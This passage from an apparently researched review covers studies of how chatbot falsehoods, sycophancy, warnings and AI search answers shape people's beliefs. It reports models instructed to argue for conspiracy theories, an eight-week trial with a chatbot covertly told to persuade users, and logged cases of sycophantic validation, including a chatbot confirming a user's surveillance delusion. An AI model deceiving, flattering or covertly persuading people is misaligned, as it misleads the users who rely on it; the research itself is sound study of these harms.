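Correction also worked. After a model promoted a theory, participants read a notice that the model might have used false information. GPT-4o then went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it started. But the correction came within minutes and dealt with each person's own conversation. Outside an experiment, people who get a false answer usually receive no such notice. The researchers also measured belief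 only during the session, so they can't say whether the harm or the correction would have lasted.

People may believe a theory a little more and still not want to endorse it publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. The share who would have posted in favor of the theory fell by 24 points after debunking. It rose by about 9 points after Claude or Grok promoted the theory, but this increase was not statistically significant for either model.

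### From planned falsehoods to accidental errors

The researchers planned the falsehoods in all these experiments, whereas an ordinary chatbot's falsehoods are usually mistakes. A reader can't tell whether a false sentence was planned, so it should mislead her equally either way. The results on wrong labels and reasons therefore probably apply to hallucinations too, although Danry and colleagues selected the most relevant of GPT-3's explanations.

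The results for whole conversations are harder to apply to accidental errors. Costello and colleagues told the models to argue like confident experts and to persist if the conversation went off topic. A model that makes a mistake without such instructions may back down when a user objects. Its errors also don't all support one conclusion. When GPT-4o argued against the theories under the accuracy instruction, about 4% of its relevant claims were still false, presumably by accident, but belief in the theories fell anyway because the rest of the argument was sound.

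Suppose a chatbot mistakenly argues for a false claim in one conversation out of 100 and raises belief in it by 12 points each time, as standard GPT-4o did when it argued for false claims on purpose. The average rise across all conversations would be 0.12 points, but for one person in 100 it would still be 12 points. That 12-point figure is probably too high for accidental errors.

Sycophancy is the main exception. The police chatbot confirmed and elaborated on false details because researchers had told it to, but training on human approval can teach a model to do much the same. If a user misremembers an argument with her sister and describes it to a sycophantic chatbot, the chatbot may repeat her mistake and add detail to it. The false-memory experiment is therefore better evidence about unplanned harm than the conspiracy experiments, even though its setting is less familiar.

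### Doubting everything and telling true from false

A remedy can reduce belief in false answers by reducing belief in all answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 90 true answers and 10 false ones, and she believes 80% of each.

| | True answers believed | False answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| She believes only 60% of everything | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| She believes 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 |

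With general doubt, she avoids two false beliefs but loses 18 true ones. In the last row, she avoids four false beliefs and loses no true ones, so she has better discernment, the ability to tell true from false. Researchers can measure discernment as belief in true answers minus belief in false ones. It is zero in the first two rows and 40 percentage points in the last.

An experiment that uses only false answers doesn't show whether people can distinguish false answers from true ones or simply doubt everything. Even if it includes true answers, the results can mislead when most answers are false, because someone who rejected every answer would usually be right. Doing the same with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would mean rejecting mostly correct answers.

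The participants studied by Yazan and colleagues often doubted the chatbot without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. When they thought a question was too hard for it, they were more likely to reject its answer, even if the answer was correct. Trust can also either help or mislead people. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued.

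The correction that Costello and colleagues used seems to have done more than make people doubt what an AI had told them. In the fourth experiment, people also had a corrective conversation after a model had argued against a theory. If the correction had only created doubt, their belief in the theory should have risen again, but the effect of the debunking remained.

### Warnings and search results

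Pay and feedback made people more selective in the puzzle experiments described earlier. Scoring rules that reward abstention could reduce errors before they reach anyone. A provider can also add to the answer itself, for example with a warning, search results or a button for checking it.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested how a warning affects people's judgments of answers from GPT-3.5. The 419 participants rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A third of the answers were true, a third slightly false and a third very false. For example, one question asked what color the sun is when seen from space. The true answer was white, the slightly false one was pale violet, and the very false one was neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Half of the participants saw a line beside each answer warning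 that it might contain inaccurate information.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 560 people and nine answers from newer models. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

| | True answers | Slightly false | Very false | Gap between true and very false |
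|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 | 1.42 |
| First experiment, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 | 1.70 |
| Second experiment, answers only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.97 |
| Second experiment, results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 1.34 |
| Second experiment, own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 1.53 |

All three remedies improved discernment. The warning and the displayed search results each lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones. Only people who searched for themselves also became more willing to believe the true answers. The search results can't explain this difference, because about 91% of them contained a correct answer in both groups. The researchers suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies the evidence for its own claims.

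Under every condition, people still rated the slightly false answers above the middle of the scale, as more accurate than not. A wrong dose or a wrong year is more like a slightly false answer than an obviously false one, so these remedies may help least with the errors that are hardest to notice.

The warning may also work less well in daily use. In the experiment, people rated the accuracy of one answer after another, so they were already looking for errors, and two-thirds of the answers were false. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small warning icon did not reduce trust in the false answer. Vicente and Matute's warning about biased AI barely changed how often people followed the AI. A user who sees the same warning under every chatbot reply for a year has even less reason to notice it.

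Providers may also hesitate to show evidence against their own products, because people who saw or ran searches rated the AI system about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 for those who saw only the answers.

### Who chooses to check

Nahar and colleagues required one group to search, but people using a chatbot at home can skip that step. Liao and Sundar compared a warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, a button that users had to click before continuing, and no verification option. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice, and that trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

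If fewer than half of users click an optional button and only they benefit, the average benefit is less than half of what the clickers get. Even that may overstate the button's effect, because people who choose to click may already be more suspicious. Requiring everyone to click removes this problem from the comparison, but users would soon tire of clicking for every reply. The experiment also used only false answers, so the fall in trust doesn't show whether the tool would help people recognize true ones.

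Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Neither the accuracy of the chatbot's answer nor its warmth had a detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether people checked an answer therefore depended mostly on their own habits.

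Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, which seems to contradict the search experiment. The likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, such as which South American country ranks second in plant biodiversity. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page supported that answer. A search helps when the results are mostly right, as they were for Nahar and colleagues.

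People who consulted other AI tools more often got more questions right, but each person did no better on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. The paper recommends consulting other AI tools, but this pattern suggests that people who use several tools differ in some way, such as knowing more about chatbots' mistakes, and not that another chatbot's opinion is a reliable check.

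Help from an AI may also fail to teach people to judge for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month deciding whether news items were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI system improved their performance by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their performance on new items without it had fallen by 15.3%. The group was small, and people may have tired of the task, so the decline needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment that includes a comparison group that never uses the AI.

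## How large the effects are in everyday use

People in experiments see false answers far more often than they would in everyday use, because researchers plant errors or pick questions that a model is bound to get wrong. Participants also usually have little to lose; a wrong answer about the turtle's color cost them ten cents at most. Researchers mostly measure beliefs within minutes, before participants have had time to forget the answer or hear a better one elsewhere.

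Experiments may overstate these effects or understate them. People may take less care over a puzzle than over their own blood pressure, which would make them look more gullible than they are. But participants know that somebody is testing them, and they talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once. At home they may use the same one every day for years and come to trust it.

### One conversation against eight weeks

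Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, directly measured the gap between the two settings. They built a chatbot platform much like ChatGPT and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

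Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots persuade well once a persuasive conversation takes place, but that such conversations rarely happen on their own. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never saw a mention of basic income.

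Rarity explains only part of the gap, though. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034/0.60), which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the weakness of a passing remark compared with a whole discussion, or the time between the remark and the survey.

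The result is reassuring about a slant on a single political topic. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 3% to 4% of the conversations in two large collections of chatbot conversations were political, and most of those were practical. The result is less reassuring about errors in general, because a hidden argument about basic income can come up only in a relevant conversation, while the woman with high blood pressure got an invented trial in direct answer to her question.

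### Counting lasting false beliefs

An estimate of the everyday effect would look like this:

lasting false beliefs = answers seen × share wrong × share accepted × share retained − false beliefs that AI corrects

"Share accepted" means the share of wrong answers that the user believes, and "share retained" the share of those that she still believes later. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that someone sees 1,000 factual answers a year. Of these, 10% are wrong, she accepts 80% of the wrong ones, and she still believes 25% of those a year later:

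1,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 20

If AI also permanently corrects 15 false beliefs she already had, she ends the year with five more false beliefs than she started with. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The ranges are invented too, but they are wider where there is less evidence.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Net false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers seen (corrections change in proportion) | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 2.5 to 10 |
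| Share wrong | 10% | 5% to 15% | −5 to 15 |
| Share accepted | 80% | 60% to 90% | 0 to 7.5 |
| Share retained | 25% | 5% to 60% | −11 to 33 |
| False beliefs corrected | 15 | 0 to 40 | 20 to −20 |

Retention and correction account for most of the uncertainty because so little is known about them that almost any value is defensible. They have no more weight in the formula than the other two multiplied terms, since doubling any of the four doubles their product.

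The rates at which people retain errors and corrections may also be linked. If people forget both equally quickly, the rate doesn't affect whether AI does net harm. The woman in the example would start with 80 new false beliefs and 60 corrections. If she kept the same share of each, anywhere from 5% to 60%, she would end up with a net 1 to 12 false beliefs.

Every term in the formula has some evidence behind it, but the later terms have less. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily. Neither report shows how many factual answers people see. The error rates reported earlier come mostly from questions researchers chose, and the acceptance rates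 from errors they planted.

Velez and colleagues provide limited evidence on how long such effects last. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave both sides. The praise moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.101 remained, or about 60%. But this result concerns attitudes rather than belief in false facts, and it covers only three weeks. The false memories of the robbery described earlier were still present after a week, when that experiment ended.

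Costello and colleagues showed that conversations with AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but the researchers arranged those conversations. The study didn't measure how often a chatbot talks someone out of a mistaken belief in everyday use.

### Risky conversations in Claude's logs

Logs of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they seldom show what people believed afterward. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the transcripts, and the researchers worked with the ratings and with summaries of groups of similar conversations.

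The researchers looked for three kinds of risk, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion). She could let it decide whether jobs matter more than wildlife (value judgment distortion). Or it could write her a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks (action distortion).

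Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for such distortion, because a transcript rarely shows a user's real values or what she did next. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who could mislead a patient because he controls what she learns and which drugs she can get, but doesn't necessarily do so.

Each conversation got a rating from "none" to "severe". For reality distortion, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information as severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases.

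Personal topics were riskier. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of all use. (The 8% is not comparable with the 0.076%, which covers only severe cases of one kind.)

The most common way chatbots distorted reality was sycophantic validation, rather than invented facts. For example, one replied "CONFIRMED" to a user who suspected that relatives and government agencies were following them. The second most common was false precision, meaning exact claims about things nobody can know. The most common subject was what another person thinks or feels. For instance, a chatbot may call an ex-boyfriend a narcissist based only on the user's side of a quarrel, which isn't enough to establish that.

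This ranking probably understates fabrication, because a model reading a transcript can easily detect that an assistant endorsed a story about surveillance but is much less likely to detect that a drug trial with a plausible title doesn't exist. The ratings were also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, and confusing those two could change the rate of severe cases a lot.

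In some conversations, users seem to have been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, they showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their values. Some had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as probable minimums, because people who never realize they were misled don't come back to complain. On the other hand, someone who tells Claude that the neighbors are spying on them already suspects it, and researchers can't tell from the logs what that person would have believed without a chatbot.

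In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did so for conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings than average to conversations with signs that a user regretted an action.

This could give developers a bad incentive if they train on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts written to invite risky replies. Picking the replies it scored highest made little difference to how many were risky. That is better than the thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, but the reward model didn't discourage risky replies either.

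Among conversations that users rated, the share of risky ones rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. One possible cause is that people send fewer complaints as models make fewer plain mistakes, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

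### What people read when AI answers first

Randomly assigning readers to different versions of a newspaper's search box allows a cleaner comparison. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, did this with 37,561 readers of the *Washington Post* in October and November 2024. Both groups searched the same archive, but one got only ordinary results, while the other also got an AI answer above them, with links to up to five articles.

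Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often and opened 6% more articles, although they opened fewer per search. They consumed 82% more information, counting both the answers and the articles, in 13% more time. Their reading covered more topics and leaned less toward the most popular ones. They also had more in common with one another, as 55% encountered at least one of the widely read topics, compared with 37% of the control group. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence against the fear that AI search will put people in separate "filter bubbles".

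Much of this depends on counting an AI answer as read once it appears on the screen. If only opened articles count, the share of readers who encountered a widely read topic was slightly lower with AI answers (35%) than without them (37%). Some readers surely read the answers, but others must have skipped them. The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, not from its text.

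The trial also did not measure whether the answers were accurate, or whether readers understood and remembered them. Lee and colleagues point out that a summary can cover many topics and still leave out qualifications or favor one account. The setting was also favorable, because everything in the archive had been through a newspaper's editors, while a search of the open web can turn up a planted story or a fake shop.

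*The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which analyzed 2.8 million search results, found that AI answers were less varied than traditional results and drew on more low-credibility sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

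People may search differently when they want a quick fact, which could explain that difference, but an experiment found a similar effect. Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to remove Overviews from Google for a random group of users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that among the 1,065 participants, showing an Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and didn't improve people's experience of searching. The missing clicks are hard to interpret because users may have learned what they needed from the Overview, or may have believed an error that the source would have corrected.

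### Whether users end up better informed

Researchers have to test people to learn what they took away from a chatbot's answers. Chatbots seem to improve knowledge compared with no help at all. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans look into crime rates or vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no outside help, but not substantively more than those who used Google.

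A larger British study also found no clear difference between chatbots and search. In the main trial of *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people researched two of four political issues, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true claims more and false claims less, and the chatbot users finished slightly sooner.

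The title slightly overstates the result, however. In the paper's statistical model, researching an issue widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and larger differences in either direction remain possible.

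In another trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to what they believed. This is surprising given the persuasion experiments, but people looking up facts may ask narrower questions than people defending an opinion.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) asked 194 people to list arguments on a topic such as school uniforms, research it with a chatbot or web search, and list arguments again. Chatbot users didn't differ significantly from search users in how many new arguments they gave or how well they reasoned, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The paper also describes experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than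 people who searched the web.

Other trials have found that AI leaves people worse off than search. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people who saw an AI overview were less likely to answer health questions correctly than those who saw ten ordinary links, but they were no less confident. *The News with ChatGPT* tested 921 people in the United States and India. Those who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognizing misinformation, especially if they used a chatbot.

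AI did better when it had a reliable source to work from. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

These trials don't support a single conclusion, and most of them gave each person one session on a topic the researchers chose. Still, they make it unlikely that ordinary chatbots leave the average user much worse informed about mainstream political issues than a search engine would.

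Surveys can't establish how large the effects are, because people can't report errors they never noticed. In the British study, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites an American survey in which about half of the people who use chatbots for news said they had come across information they believed to be wrong, and a third said it was hard to tell what was true. Both findings can be right, since a chatbot can be accurate overall and still make mistakes that people notice. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research on users who know that the answers are imperfect and prefer them anyway.

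Few people depend on chatbots alone for news. In the 2026 survey discussed in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), 10% of respondents around the world had used one for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. The typical user was already keen on news, so they had other chances to come across a correction. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a quarrel with their sister may consult nothing else.

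### Compared with what

The formula for lasting false beliefs gives the net number people end up with from using AI, but the effect of having AI also depends on what they would have done without it. In the invented example, AI left the user with a net five false beliefs. If she would have ended up with eight by putting the same questions to a search engine, then AI reduced the number by three, even though it gave her 100 wrong answers. If she would have ended up with two, then AI added three.

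For medical questions, current evidence favors people's usual methods over chatbots, at least those using older models. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people without a chatbot were 1.57 times as likely as those with one to name one of the more serious "red flag" conditions.

Asking a chatbot is so easy that people often ask things they would otherwise not have looked up. The *Washington Post*'s readers searched 29% more when they got AI answers. Suppose someone who would have made 100 searches makes 129 instead, and one answer in ten is wrong either way. If she believes everything she reads, she picks up about 13 false beliefs instead of 10, but also 116 true ones instead of 90. Counting only false beliefs, she is worse off. Most people would say she is better informed, but whether they would be right depends on what the three extra errors were about.

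The comparison is also getting harder because ordinary search now often includes AI. About 18% of the Google searches in the study of click behavior produced an AI Overview. A participant told to "just use Google" may therefore read an AI answer anyway, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by removing the Overviews from the page.
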